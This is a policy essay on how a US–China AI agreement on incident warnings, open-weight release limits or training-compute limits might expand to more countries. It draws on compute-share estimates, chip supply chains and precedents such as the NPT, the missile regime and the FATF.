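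An agreement between only the US and China would cover the developers of the leading open-weight models, but not France's Mistral. On Artificial Analysis's index in September and October 2026, the three highest-scoring open-weight models were Chinese: Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro with 46.3 (according to Xiaomi), GLM-5.3 with 45 and Kimi K3 with 44. Mistral Large 4 had 38. These scores are not comparable with the 51 that GLM-5.2 had in June, because Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.3 of its index in early September.

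Suppose the United States and China had agreed in October to forbid new open-weight releases scoring above 40. The rule would have applied at once to the next models from all three leading developers. It would not have applied to Mistral, which was two points below the limit and would have been free to exceed it.

The models already published would have stayed in circulation, so anyone could still have used one that scored 46.3. The rule would therefore make a difference only once a Chinese or American developer withheld a better model, and it would begin to fail once a developer elsewhere published one. Mistral was 8.3 points short, a gap it would close in about ten months if it gained 10 points a year, or about five months if it gained 20. Both rates are illustrations. Mistral might move faster by training on the outputs of Chinese models, or more slowly if Chinese companies stopped publishing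 their methods.

Bringing in France would cover Mistral, but the parties would then have to consider the next developer down. Membership for kind B therefore depends on a ranking that changes every few months. A general index may also measure the wrong thing. Chan notes that experts consider tools for designing viral vectors and engineering proteins especially risky. A university group can build these specialised programs without having a strong general model. A release rule that covered them would need to include countries that are nowhere near the top of Artificial Analysis's index.

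Companies can also avoid a rule by publishing through a subsidiary elsewhere if it binds only developers on a party's territory, or by moving their headquarters if it binds only companies headquartered there. The United States and China could close much of this gap by themselves if each applied its rule both to developers on its territory and to companies headquartered there.

### Whether misusers would go elsewhere

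Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese contributor to the same collection as Chan, thinks that the United States and China cannot solve the problem of non-state actors by themselves. Zheng's argument starts from what Chan calls "safety arbitrage", in which a criminal or terrorist looks for the least restrictive AI system in either country. Chan proposes common American and Chinese guidelines to prevent this, and Zheng extends the reasoning to the rest of the world. AI is cheap to obtain and easy to copy, and companies sell it widely, often beyond effective government oversight. A misuser needs only one lax supplier, so if only the United States and China tighten their rules, misusers will turn to a country that has not.

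Zheng compares this with nuclear weapons. The nuclear regime kept them from terrorists through tight controls on critical materials and technology, duties on each state to regulate the institutions and people under its jurisdiction, and a shared conviction among the major powers that nuclear terrorism is unacceptable. AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, so controls of the first kind would work less well for AI. Much more depends on national duties and shared norms, and both need many countries to take part. Zheng concludes that US–China cooperation is necessary but "far from sufficient".

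The argument is right that misusers would move to unguarded models, but it leaves out that these models are usually weaker than the guarded ones. A two-country rule would therefore still protect against attacks that need more capability than the best unguarded model offers, though this protection would shrink as unguarded models improved.

A second difficulty is that people who want to misuse AI currently have no reason to look beyond the United States and China for models. The most capable models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards come from China, and American policy also encourages open release. Misusers turning to third countries would become a serious problem only after both governments had agreed to restrict their own developers, which they have not yet done.

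Zheng also begins with two countries, proposing that they agree on red lines for AI, promote these through regional and global forums, and then work through the United Nations, without trying to deny the technology to everyone else. Qi Haotian, writing in the same collection, gives a reason for that restraint. Many developing countries are badly exposed to AI-enabled crime and lack the means to enforce rules against it, but they also fear that safety rules will keep them from catching up. They have much more interest in joining an agreement that helps them deal with misuse than one that mainly restricts what they may have.

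### Training limits and the supply of chips

Kind C, a halt to training, needs the most members. Scher and colleagues say it has to extend to all countries to work. Their draft treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities, which would affect small data centres almost everywhere. To enforce it, the parties would have to count new chips as factories make them and find the ones already in use.

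Only a few countries need to take part in counting new chips, because few companies make the essential parts. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, as Outlook India's *The AI Race* explains. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and Prospect's *Who cares where chips come from?* (2026) also lists Samsung among the few companies that run the most advanced chip plants. Japan and the Netherlands are China's main foreign sources of critical chipmaking machines, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*.

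China's own factories can do little to replace these suppliers yet. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory.

Trade volume is a poor guide to which countries have to take part. In Allianz Trade's *How AI is rewiring global trade*, Hong Kong accounts for 11% of world trade in a broad class of AI-related goods and Japan for only 3%. Yet a chip count would need to cover Japan's machines but not Hong Kong's factories.

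Taiwan is the most important country on this list and the hardest to include. China regards it as part of its territory and would not accept it as a state party. Michael O'Hanlon ends his essay in the Brookings collection by urging China and Taiwan to find a workable way to live together, because he doubts that efforts against misuse can succeed while the major powers use their technology against one another. An AI agreement could hardly wait for that, so it would have to reach TSMC some other way, perhaps through the American companies that design the chips it makes.

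The other countries on the list would face an awkward change of role, because Washington now enlists them to keep technology from China. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies should use a brief opportunity to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. Under an agreement of kind C, some of the same governments would open their chip records to a body that China helps run.

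### How much computing power two countries would leave out

Finding existing chips requires many more countries to take part. Estimates suggest the United States and China together account for 80% to 90% of AI computing power. Epoch AI used customs and production data to trace where chips have gone since 2022. An older Epoch AI comparison covers large clusters of chips, and Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects who will own computing power in 2031. The last column below shows what remains after subtracting the United States and China. For 2031, it instead adds the forecast's figures for Europe and the rest of the world.

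| What the estimate measures | Source | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where AI computing power has ended up since 2022 | Epoch AI | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Performance of AI clusters, May 2025 | Epoch AI | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| Projected ownership, 2031 | Europe 2031 | about 69% | about 15% | about 16% |

The Chinese share is uncertain. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who use Epoch AI's data on clusters, treat the Chinese numbers as a lower bound because China publishes so little. The American share has been growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's estimates, puts the US share of each year's new computing power at 60% to 63% from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

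No country stands out in the remainder. The EU has less than 5% of the world total, according to NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*, which names the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and India as rising hosts. India has 1.6%, according to the Indian news outlet ABP Live. Europe's share of the remainder may shrink. Europe 2031 counts almost 24 gigawatts in very large projects planned outside the United States, China and Europe, and expects Europe to have 21 gigawatts in total by 2031. Some of those projects may never open, and Epoch AI warned in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

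For an agreement of kind C, even 18% is a great deal. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100 chips, so 18% would be about 3.1 million. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a developer gets 40% of that speed in practice, the number of chips needed to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days is

10²⁶ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 32,000

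The computing power outside the two countries is almost a hundred times that amount, and India's share alone is more than eight times. These figures are rough because the shares and the total come from different counts, and the chips belong to many owners who use them for other things. But they show that covering 82% of the world's computing power does not make a training limit 82% effective, since a single developer outside the agreement needs only about 1% of the remaining computing power to exceed the limit.

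The two governments have some reach beyond their borders. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Washington can regulate them wherever they build. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a machine's location also doesn't determine who uses it, because customers can rent many of these systems remotely. NDTV cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese company ByteDance was using 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud partner, which American rules then allowed. If each chip was at least as fast as an H100, that would be enough for the run calculated above. Washington has since restricted such access. Enforcing such a restriction requires knowing who the customers are, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know this unless cloud companies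 have to identify them.

### Reasons to keep the agreement small

The main argument for limiting the agreement to two countries is that the United States and China have most of the computing power. They also account for nearly all the estimated computation used to train frontier models, according to a chart by Poleg based on Epoch AI's database of notable models. A third country would add little by comparison, and every new member makes the agreement harder to run.

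The clearest problem with adding parties is that each one may be able to veto changes. If each party would accept a given change with probability p, and the parties decide independently, all n of them accept it with probability pⁿ. If p is 0.9, two parties agree 81% of the time, ten parties 35% and twenty parties 12%. Real governments influence one another, so the decline would be less steep, but an agreement that has to lower its compute threshold every year will not work if many votes fail. Scher and colleagues therefore want the treaty to bind every country but only a few to make decisions. An executive council would govern their treaty, starting with the United States and China, and could later admit states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development.

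Secrecy matters most for kind A. A useful warning may describe a software flaw that nobody has fixed, or reveal how an intelligence service learned of a theft, so governments will say less if twenty others are listening. Verification under kind C raises the same problem, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their proposal.

A small group can also get help from other countries without admitting them. In 2018 the United States began pressing the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling its extreme ultraviolet machines to Chinese customers, and ASML maintains that it has never shipped one to China, as Outlook India reports. This didn't require a multilateral treaty. But the case was unusually easy because one company sold a few enormous machines, whereas chips are small and pass through many hands.

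However, an agreement between two governments lasts only as long as they get along. Miller notes in *The chip war's next battleground* that the Shenzhen summit ended without extending the US–China trade truce, which expires in January, and he expects AI supply chains to become the main area of conflict. If the two countries fell out, other members might keep an incident channel or a chip register running.

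There is a good case for starting an agreement of kind A with two countries and adding hosts and developers as trust allows. An agreement of kind B can also start with two, provided the parties are ready to bring in the next developer before it reaches the release limit. A bilateral agreement of kind C would be out of date almost from the start unless chip makers and the main data-centre hosts cooperated, with or without a vote.

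### Signs that the circle is too narrow or too wide

American export controls on chips show that a restriction can be evaded through other countries when too few enforce it. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, interprets the difference as a possible sign of smuggling, though customs figures from two countries rarely match exactly. C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. They were worth only about $13.4 million in total, but C4ADS examined just six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents named. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the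 equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's computing power.

None of these transit countries makes leading AI chips or trains frontier models, so a list based on industrial strength would miss them. Under an agreement of kind C, similar gaps in trade records would show which customs services had to join. Under kind B, a sign that another country had to join would be an open-weight model from a non-party state that came close to the release limit, or a developer that moved its releases abroad. Under kind A, the sign would be an incident that a third government knew about days before either party did.

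No AI agreement has yet had enough members with binding duties to show the opposite failure, but its signs are predictable. Warnings would become vague or arrive after the news had reported the incident. The United States and China would go back to settling urgent matters privately and tell the other members afterwards. Revisions would also fall behind the technology, and this lag is the easiest sign to measure. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 16-fold a year, a six-month delay in lowering a threshold leaves it four times too high. If the compute falls threefold a year, the same delay leaves the threshold about 1.7 times too high. The parties could compare that loss with what a new member brings. A country with 1% of the world's chips would probably not be worth admitting if it could block revisions.

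## How earlier agreements among a few states were opened to many

Governments that found an agreement write its rules, and those that join later must accept the rules or bargain for changes. Latecomers' ability to change the rules varied widely among four agreements that a few states began: the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) of 1987 and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) of 1989. The United States and the Soviet Union led the work on the two treaties, and the G7 set up the other two. China did not help found any of the four. It later joined the NPT and the FATF, but has never joined the test ban or the MTCR.

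### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom negotiated the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow in ten days in July 1963, after eight years of failed talks. Verification had been the main obstacle, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. The Western powers wanted inspectors on Soviet soil, because instruments abroad could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union would allow three inspections a year, but the United States wanted at least seven. The three governments avoided the dispute by leaving most underground tests out of the treaty. They banned explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where both sides thought their own instruments could detect a violation. They also banned underground explosions that sent radioactive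 debris across a border.

They then opened the finished treaty, reproduced in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, to every state that accepted its terms, but kept a privileged position for the three "Original Parties". The treaty took effect once those three had ratified it, regardless of how many others had, and each of the three can block any amendment. Any party may leave on three months' notice.

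Other countries joined quickly. By 10 October 1963, when the treaty entered into force, 105 more governments had signed, and only ten of the 111 members of the United Nations had not, according to Schwelb's *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty and International Law* (1964). Most of the new signatories had no nuclear weapons to test, so they gave up little by signing, and fallout had alarmed people around the world since an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat in 1954.

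The founders of the test ban treaty also found a way to include governments that some of them did not recognise. In 1960 the United States had proposed admitting any "state or authority", but the Soviet Union rejected this. The treaty instead let governments sign in Washington, London or Moscow. East Germany signed only in Moscow, and the Republic of China, the government on Taiwan, only in Washington. (The treaty database of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists Moscow for Taiwan, which is probably a mistake, since the Soviet Union recognised Beijing.) Taiwan's authorities said they would continue to observe the treaty after Washington recognised Beijing in 1979. A similar arrangement might help bring Taiwan's chip industry into an AI agreement. But the test ban's founders never had to persuade Beijing to accept Taiwan's signature, because Beijing refused to sign.

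France also refused. In *Letter From President Kennedy to President de Gaulle*, Kennedy asked de Gaulle to put off his decision and offered to explore alternatives that might make French tests unnecessary. Three days before the French received the letter, Under Secretary of State Ball had objected in *Memorandum from Ball to President Kennedy, July 22*, warning that other countries would take an offer of nuclear help as a retreat from the policy of discouraging independent nuclear forces. De Gaulle did not change his mind, and Time's *Cold War* quotes his remark that the treaty "cannot inconvenience anybody, and in any case, not us".

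China responded with a proposal it could be sure the others would reject. On 31 July 1963 it called for the destruction of all nuclear weapons and a world conference of heads of government, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*. When China tested its first bomb in October 1964, its government's *The Atomic Bomb, Statement of the Government* (1964) described the treaty as an attempt "to consolidate the nuclear monopoly of the three nuclear powers". An American assessment quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* had predicted that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would seek as many signatures as possible to isolate China. He got the signatures, but the wide membership did not quickly end atmospheric testing by the two most important governments outside the treaty. France continued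 until 1974 and China until 1980.

Each party checked the others with its own instruments, and only a few countries had good ones. Declassified papers published by the National Security Archive (2013), a research institute at George Washington University, show how the superpowers handled breaches. Underground tests sometimes leaked radioactive material, and in January 1965 the United States collected debris from a Soviet test outside Soviet territory. The Soviet ambassador denied that any had crossed the border. In December 1970 an American test called Baneberry sent a radioactive cloud about 8,000 feet into the air, and Canada detected particles from it. The negotiators had never settled whether the ban covered gases as well as particles. By the early 1970s American officials spoke of a "gentlemen's agreement" not to publicise such leaks, because publicity could have strengthened opposition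 to all nuclear testing.

Two governments running an AI incident channel could fall into the same habit. Each would prefer to keep some of its own incidents quiet, and the other members might learn only of the incidents they detected themselves.

The later parties could propose amendments but could not adopt them on their own. In August 1988 Mexico, Indonesia, Peru, Sri Lanka, Yugoslavia and Venezuela proposed extending the ban to all underground nuclear tests. Enough parties supported the proposal to force a conference, which met in January 1991, but the United States announced that it would block any amendment. Governments had to negotiate a separate comprehensive treaty, which China and France signed in 1996 but which has still not entered into force.

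The treaty reduced fallout but did much less to restrain the arms race, because the superpowers moved their tests underground. The Nuclear Museum's online history of the treaty quotes the historian Richard Rhodes as saying that it slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. But in April 1964, American intelligence analysts concluded that the cost of underground testing would not deter a country that wanted a bomb.

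### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

Ireland proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons at the United Nations in 1959, but serious drafting did not begin until 1967. The United States and the Soviet Union, which jointly chaired the disarmament committee in Geneva, wrote the draft together. They agreed on almost everything except inspections. In June 1967 they decided to let the other countries discuss the rest of the text while they kept working on a verification clause, as The Press' *Nuclear Treaty* (1967) reported. On 24 August they presented identical drafts that left Article III, on nuclear safeguards, blank.

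The disagreement was over who would inspect Western Europe. The European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM) already had its own inspectors, and its members saw no need for more from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Soviet Union suspected that American allies inspecting one another would overlook violations. In November the United States proposed that countries could make arrangements with the IAEA individually or as a group. The agency could then use EURATOM's system while satisfying itself that nobody was diverting nuclear material. The Soviet Union accepted in January 1968. By then other governments were pressing both superpowers to finish. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) describes a Soviet diplomat telling his American counterpart that they had only a month or two before the countries without nuclear weapons united against them.

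Leaving the article blank worked because the two governments' positions were close. Both accepted that there should be inspections and that the IAEA should have some part in them. The blank also gave other countries five months to press for additions. The next draft had eleven articles instead of eight, according to the records of the Geneva committee, the ENDC. Mexico had first suggested an article on disarmament and also pressed for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Italy and West Germany objected to a treaty of unlimited duration and got a term of 25 years. Further changes followed before the UN General Assembly endorsed the text in June.

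The bargain that emerged rests on three articles:

- Article III requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept nuclear safeguards. The IAEA's inspectors compare a country's accounts of its nuclear material with what they find at its facilities.
- Article IV recognises every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and calls for cooperation in providing it.
- Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline.

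The treaty also defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that tested a device before 1967. France and China therefore qualified for the privileged group without having helped write the rules. Both stayed out for more than twenty years before joining in 1992.

India had not tested a nuclear weapon by that date. Canada warned Prime Minister Indira Gandhi that India could lose economic aid and nuclear cooperation if it refused to sign. She replied that, with China and Pakistan as neighbors, she had to keep the option of building a bomb. Vikram Sarabhai, the head of India's atomic energy commission, named terms that might have won his support, including a freeze on the superpowers' arsenals and stronger guarantees against nuclear threats, but the superpowers would not go that far. India tested what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive in 1974.

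Some countries refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because others had refused. Pakistan would not sign unless India did, and Argentina and Chile held back because Brazil had not signed. The three South American countries joined in the 1990s, but India and Pakistan never did, and both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Israel also never joined and developed nuclear weapons, though it has never confirmed having them.

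North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Before the treaty opened for signature, a State Department analyst had foreseen that a member could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy", by building most of what it needed for a bomb, and then leave. Inspectors can report what a member does, but they cannot keep it from withdrawing, and the treaty has no enforcement procedure of its own.

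The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's record is better than many people expected. In the mid-1960s American intelligence thought that as many as 15 countries had reasons to acquire nuclear weapons. Only five more countries acquired them after 1968, and one of those, South Africa, gave its weapons up. Scholars disagree about how much credit the treaty deserves. The Norwegian analysts Morten Maerli and Sverre Lodgaard believe the number would have been much higher without the treaty. Etel Solingen, who studied why governments seek or renounce the bomb, gives more weight to leaders' concern for their own political survival. American security guarantees also persuaded some allies that they did not need a bomb, so the treaty's effect is hard to isolate.

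The original bargain still causes disputes. When the 25 years ran out in 1995, the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, and Arab states obtained a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement at a review conference over a proposal for a meeting on that zone. Russia blocked agreement at the next conference, in 2022, over references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied. A third consecutive conference failed in May 2026. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* reports that one delegation insisted on criticism of Iran, which Iran rejected, and that Iran wanted the text to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

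The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty stays in force when its parties fail to agree on a review, but experts cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) thought that these failures had weakened its legitimacy. In *The fault lines that persist six months on*, an analysis from the UN's disarmament research institute, Khotcholava (2026) found the parties still divided over non-proliferation, peaceful uses and disarmament, the subjects of the treaty's original 1968 bargain.

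### The Missile Technology Control Regime

After several years of private talks, the G7 governments announced on 16 April 1987 that each would apply the same export guidelines to the same list of missile-related equipment. They signed no treaty, and each government still decides for itself whether to license a sale.

The strictest rules apply to complete rockets and drones that can carry a payload of 500 kilograms or more at least 300 kilometres, which is roughly what it takes to deliver a simple nuclear warhead. Governments are supposed to refuse nearly all exports of these rockets and drones, and they do not license the sale of factories for making them. They decide case by case whether to allow exports from a longer list of parts and materials, many of which have civilian uses. In 1993 the members widened the purpose of the rules to cover missiles for chemical and biological weapons.

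The regime has no inspections, penalties or permanent secretariat. Members tell one another which exports they have refused, and they are expected to consult before allowing a sale that another member has refused. Without consultation, a government could refuse a sale and lose the business, only for an ally's company to make the same sale.

Membership of the Missile Technology Control Regime grew from 7 countries to 35, most recently with India in 2016. New members need the consent of all existing members. They receive information about exports that other members have refused and a say in revising the list of controlled items, but no promise of missile technology. Countries can also follow the guidelines without joining, as Israel has done since the early 1990s.

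For more than thirty years, with interruptions and disputes, China has been expected to apply the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, which it did not write and cannot vote to change. In the 1980s it sold Saudi Arabia missiles with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres. The United States imposed sanctions in 1991 over missile transfers to Pakistan and lifted them after China promised in 1992 to observe the guidelines. China made further promises in 1994 and 2000, and in 2002 it issued its own export regulations with a control list similar to the regime's. When it applied to join in 2004, the members could not agree to admit it, largely because of American concern about continuing exports by Chinese companies.

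The regime has made missiles harder to obtain but has not cut off every supplier. Export controls and diplomatic pressure helped end Condor II, a missile project that involved Argentina, Egypt and Iraq and relied on European companies. But one supplier outside the group was enough for Pakistan and Iran to obtain medium-range missiles. North Korea, which has never followed the guidelines, sold missile technology to both countries, and in 1998 each tested a missile derived from a North Korean design.

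A powerful member can also easily reinterpret rules that exist only as national policy. In 2020 the United States announced that it would treat many large, slower drones as outside the strictest category, after other members had failed to agree to the change.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 leaders created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at their Paris summit in July 1989 to fight the laundering of drug money. It began with 16 members: the seven governments, the European Commission and eight other countries. By April 1990 it had issued forty recommendations, including that governments make money laundering a crime and require banks to identify their customers, keep records and watch for suspicious transactions. It added recommendations on terrorist financing after the attacks of September 2001. The FATF was not founded by a treaty, and its recommendations take effect only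 when governments write them into national law.

The Financial Action Task Force has about 40 countries and organisations as full members, but nine regional bodies apply the same standards elsewhere, so more than 200 jurisdictions have committed themselves to its recommendations. The regional bodies also make it possible to include some members whose status is disputed. Taiwan belongs to the Asia/Pacific Group under the name "Chinese Taipei", alongside China.

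The FATF's evaluations follow roughly these steps:

1. The country under review submits its laws and regulations. Assessors rate it on each of the forty recommendations, from "compliant" to "non-compliant".
2. A team of legal, financial and police experts from other governments visits for about two weeks to find out whether the laws work in practice. They rate eleven outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict launderers and whether investigators can discover who really owns a company.
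3. The members discuss the draft report at a plenary meeting, settle the ratings and publish it.
4. A country with very poor ratings enters a closer review and normally has a year to improve. In the round of evaluations that began in 2013, failing twenty of the forty recommendations was enough to send it there.
5. If serious weaknesses remain, the country agrees to an action plan with deadlines, and the FATF names it publicly as a jurisdiction "under increased monitoring". This is the grey list.
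6. Once the country has completed the plan, assessors visit again to confirm it, and the members vote by consensus to take it off the list.

The FATF can put a country on its black list if the country's failings are more dangerous or it will not cooperate. The FATF then asks all governments to make their banks check business with that country more closely and, in the worst cases, to apply countermeasures such as limiting financial dealings with it. North Korea and Iran have been on the list for years.

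The FATF first used the lists to put pressure on non-members. In June 2000 it named 15 countries and territories as uncooperative, most of them small financial centres that had played no part in writing the recommendations. Russia, which was also on the list, changed its laws, came off the list in 2002 and joined the FATF in 2003.

China joined the FATF by a gentler route. It helped found a regional body for Eurasia in 2004 and became an FATF observer in 2005. It passed an anti-money-laundering law in 2006, and assessors visited that November. The FATF admitted it in June 2007, although the evaluation had found substantial gaps that China still had to close. A Chinese official held the FATF's rotating presidency from 2019 to 2020. With both the FATF and the missile regime, China moved towards rules that the G7 had written, but the FATF gave it a series of steps leading to membership, whereas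 the missile regime required the approval of governments that distrusted China's exports.

The lists hurt the countries on them. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime sooner than comparable countries, partly because banks and investors reacted to the listing. The FATF doesn't need the power to punish countries itself as long as private companies treat its lists as a warning.

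Whether any of this stops much crime is far less certain. In a 2022 review of its own work, the FATF reported that 76% of assessed countries had satisfactory laws and rules, up from 36% in 2012, but that in many countries they still worked poorly. Ronald Pol, a New Zealand researcher, estimated in 2020 that the worldwide effort reduced criminal finances by less than 0.1% and that compliance cost companies more than a hundred times what governments recovered. His estimate is based mainly on confiscated money, so it leaves out crime that the rules deterred, and it depends on very uncertain figures for criminals' total earnings. Even so, nobody has produced good evidence of a large reduction in laundering.

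Critics also object to the lists' effects on countries. Banks sometimes cut off whole groups of customers in poor countries because checking them costs more than they bring in, and some governments have used rules on terrorist financing against charities and political opponents. The FATF acknowledged both problems when it began a study of unintended consequences in 2021. Few large financial powers have been listed. In 2016 assessors gave the United States the lowest rating for its ability to identify the owners of companies, but it never appeared on the grey list. For the current round, the FATF has changed its criteria to focus on richer countries and larger financial sectors and give the poorest countries more time.

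Politics can also affect the FATF's listing decisions. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said in 2021 that his government's efforts had helped keep Pakistan on the grey list. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not agree to Ukraine's requests to blacklist it.

### How the four compare

| | Test ban | NPT | Missile regime | FATF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
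| Founders | United States, Soviet Union, United Kingdom | United States and Soviet Union led the drafting | G7 | G7, European Commission and eight other countries |
| Speed | Ten days of final talks; in force within three months | Almost a year from joint draft to signature; in force in 1970 | Several years of private talks; rules applied at once | Nine months from founding to first standards |
| Reach | 108 signatories by October 1963 | Almost all states | 35 members, plus countries that follow the rules from outside | About 40 members; more than 200 jurisdictions committed |
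| Checking | Each party's own instruments | International inspectors, chiefly in states without nuclear weapons | None; members report refused exports | Evaluation by officials of other governments, with published ratings |
| States with no part in drafting | Could sign, but the founders could veto changes | Won new articles before signature; some objectors stayed out | Could lose access to technology | Could face public listing and a loss of foreign capital |

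The test ban spread fastest and required the least of most countries that joined. The NPT took longer because countries without nuclear weapons had to accept inspections and give up the option of acquiring such weapons, and they wanted something in return. How quickly countries join is therefore a poor sign of success by itself. A hundred countries might sign an AI agreement within a few months if most of them had no frontier developers, but their signatures would do little to restrain the few countries that did.

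Rules that were not in a treaty were quicker to revise. The FATF has rewritten its recommendations several times since 1990, and the missile regime's members regularly update their equipment list. By contrast, any founder of the test ban treaty could block an amendment. Governments that must keep lowering a threshold for training compute have good reason to put the number in a technical list outside the treaty text, though requiring consensus to change the list can still cause delays, as it has in the missile regime.

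Excluded states responded differently depending on what the founders offered them. France and China saw the test ban as a way to freeze them in an inferior position, but they eventually accepted the NPT, which recognized them as nuclear-weapon states. India never accepted the NPT, which would have permanently denied it that status. An AI limit that let American and Chinese companies keep models nobody else was allowed to build would invite the same objection from many more countries.

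### What depends on nuclear material or on banks

The 1963 test ban worked without inspectors because explosions and fallout can be detected from far away. The closest equivalent in AI is the publication of a model's weights, which anyone can see. Two governments that distrusted each other's inspectors could likewise forbid only what they can observe, which would mean a rule of kind B for open-weight models. But the test ban pushed nuclear testing underground, and this rule would leave training and private use unrestricted. A government could comply fully while its companies privately built more dangerous models.

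The IAEA can count nuclear material because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make or replace. Chips are the closest equivalent in AI, but the training compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. In the collection that Chan opens, O'Hanlon cites the Biological Weapons Convention, for which governments have never managed to create a verification system, as a warning about technologies that fit into ordinary laboratories.

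Missile controls depend on goods that cross borders, such as rocket motors, which governments can refuse to license and customs officers can stop. The same methods can work for chips and chipmaking machines, but not for model weights that a developer has already put on the internet. The missile regime's members can share information about buyers they have refused, and cloud companies could do something similar for customers they have turned away. The NPT and the missile regime were designed for governments, so the UN Security Council had to add duties concerning non-state actors in Resolution 1540 of 2004.

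The FATF's pressure depends on banks. Money moving between countries usually passes through licensed institutions that keep records and can lose their own access to foreign banks if they deal with a risky country. Someone running a downloaded model on a private computer needs no such intermediary. No market yet exists that would react to a bad rating of a country's AI rules as investors react to the grey list, though restricting access to chips and cloud services might put similar pressure on states that buy them abroad.

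Peer evaluation can be used outside banking. Officials from several countries could read another government's rules for AI developers, interview its regulators, check whether developers really run the required evaluations, and publish ratings. The G7, which already has a voluntary reporting process for AI developers, has used this kind of method before. But when the FATF was founded in 1989, its members already licensed and supervised their banks, so they could add new duties to an existing system. An AI body would lack that advantage, and its assessors would find little to assess in a country where no agency has the authority to demand a developer's test results.

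## Choosing a route from two countries to many

Proposals for widening an AI agreement differ mainly in who writes the rules and when other countries join. The United States and China could write them and invite others to join. The United States could write them with its allies and approach China later, or all states could negotiate them at the United Nations. A less demanding proposal begins with short political statements by the United States and China, which other governments then adopt. By late November 2026, none of these routes had produced a binding rule.

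### Two governments govern and others join

The most detailed design is the kind C treaty that Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted in November 2025. It gives control to an Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China. The council sets policy, adopts the budget, approves inspections of suspicious sites and appoints the Director-General of a technical body. The council can act only if all its members agree. The technical body does the daily work and proposes changes to the rules, and any council member can veto its decisions.

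The Director-General can change a compute threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. This power would help most with sudden advances, such as the transformer, which by one estimate cut the compute needed for training about sevenfold. Routine reductions would still need both governments' consent.

The council can admit new members by consensus, so either founder could block a candidate. It can also invite selected parties to its discussions and show them sensitive information without giving them a vote. This would suit countries such as the Netherlands and South Korea, whose companies the treaty depends on. Taiwan could take part without signing the treaty. It is not a party to the NPT, but it already lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the agency and the United States.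 Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for AI.

Other states would join by accepting the limits on training and research and moving their larger groups of AI chips into declared facilities. In return, they would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Sanctions might persuade reluctant states. Only Council members would fund the regular budget. The treaty would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades.

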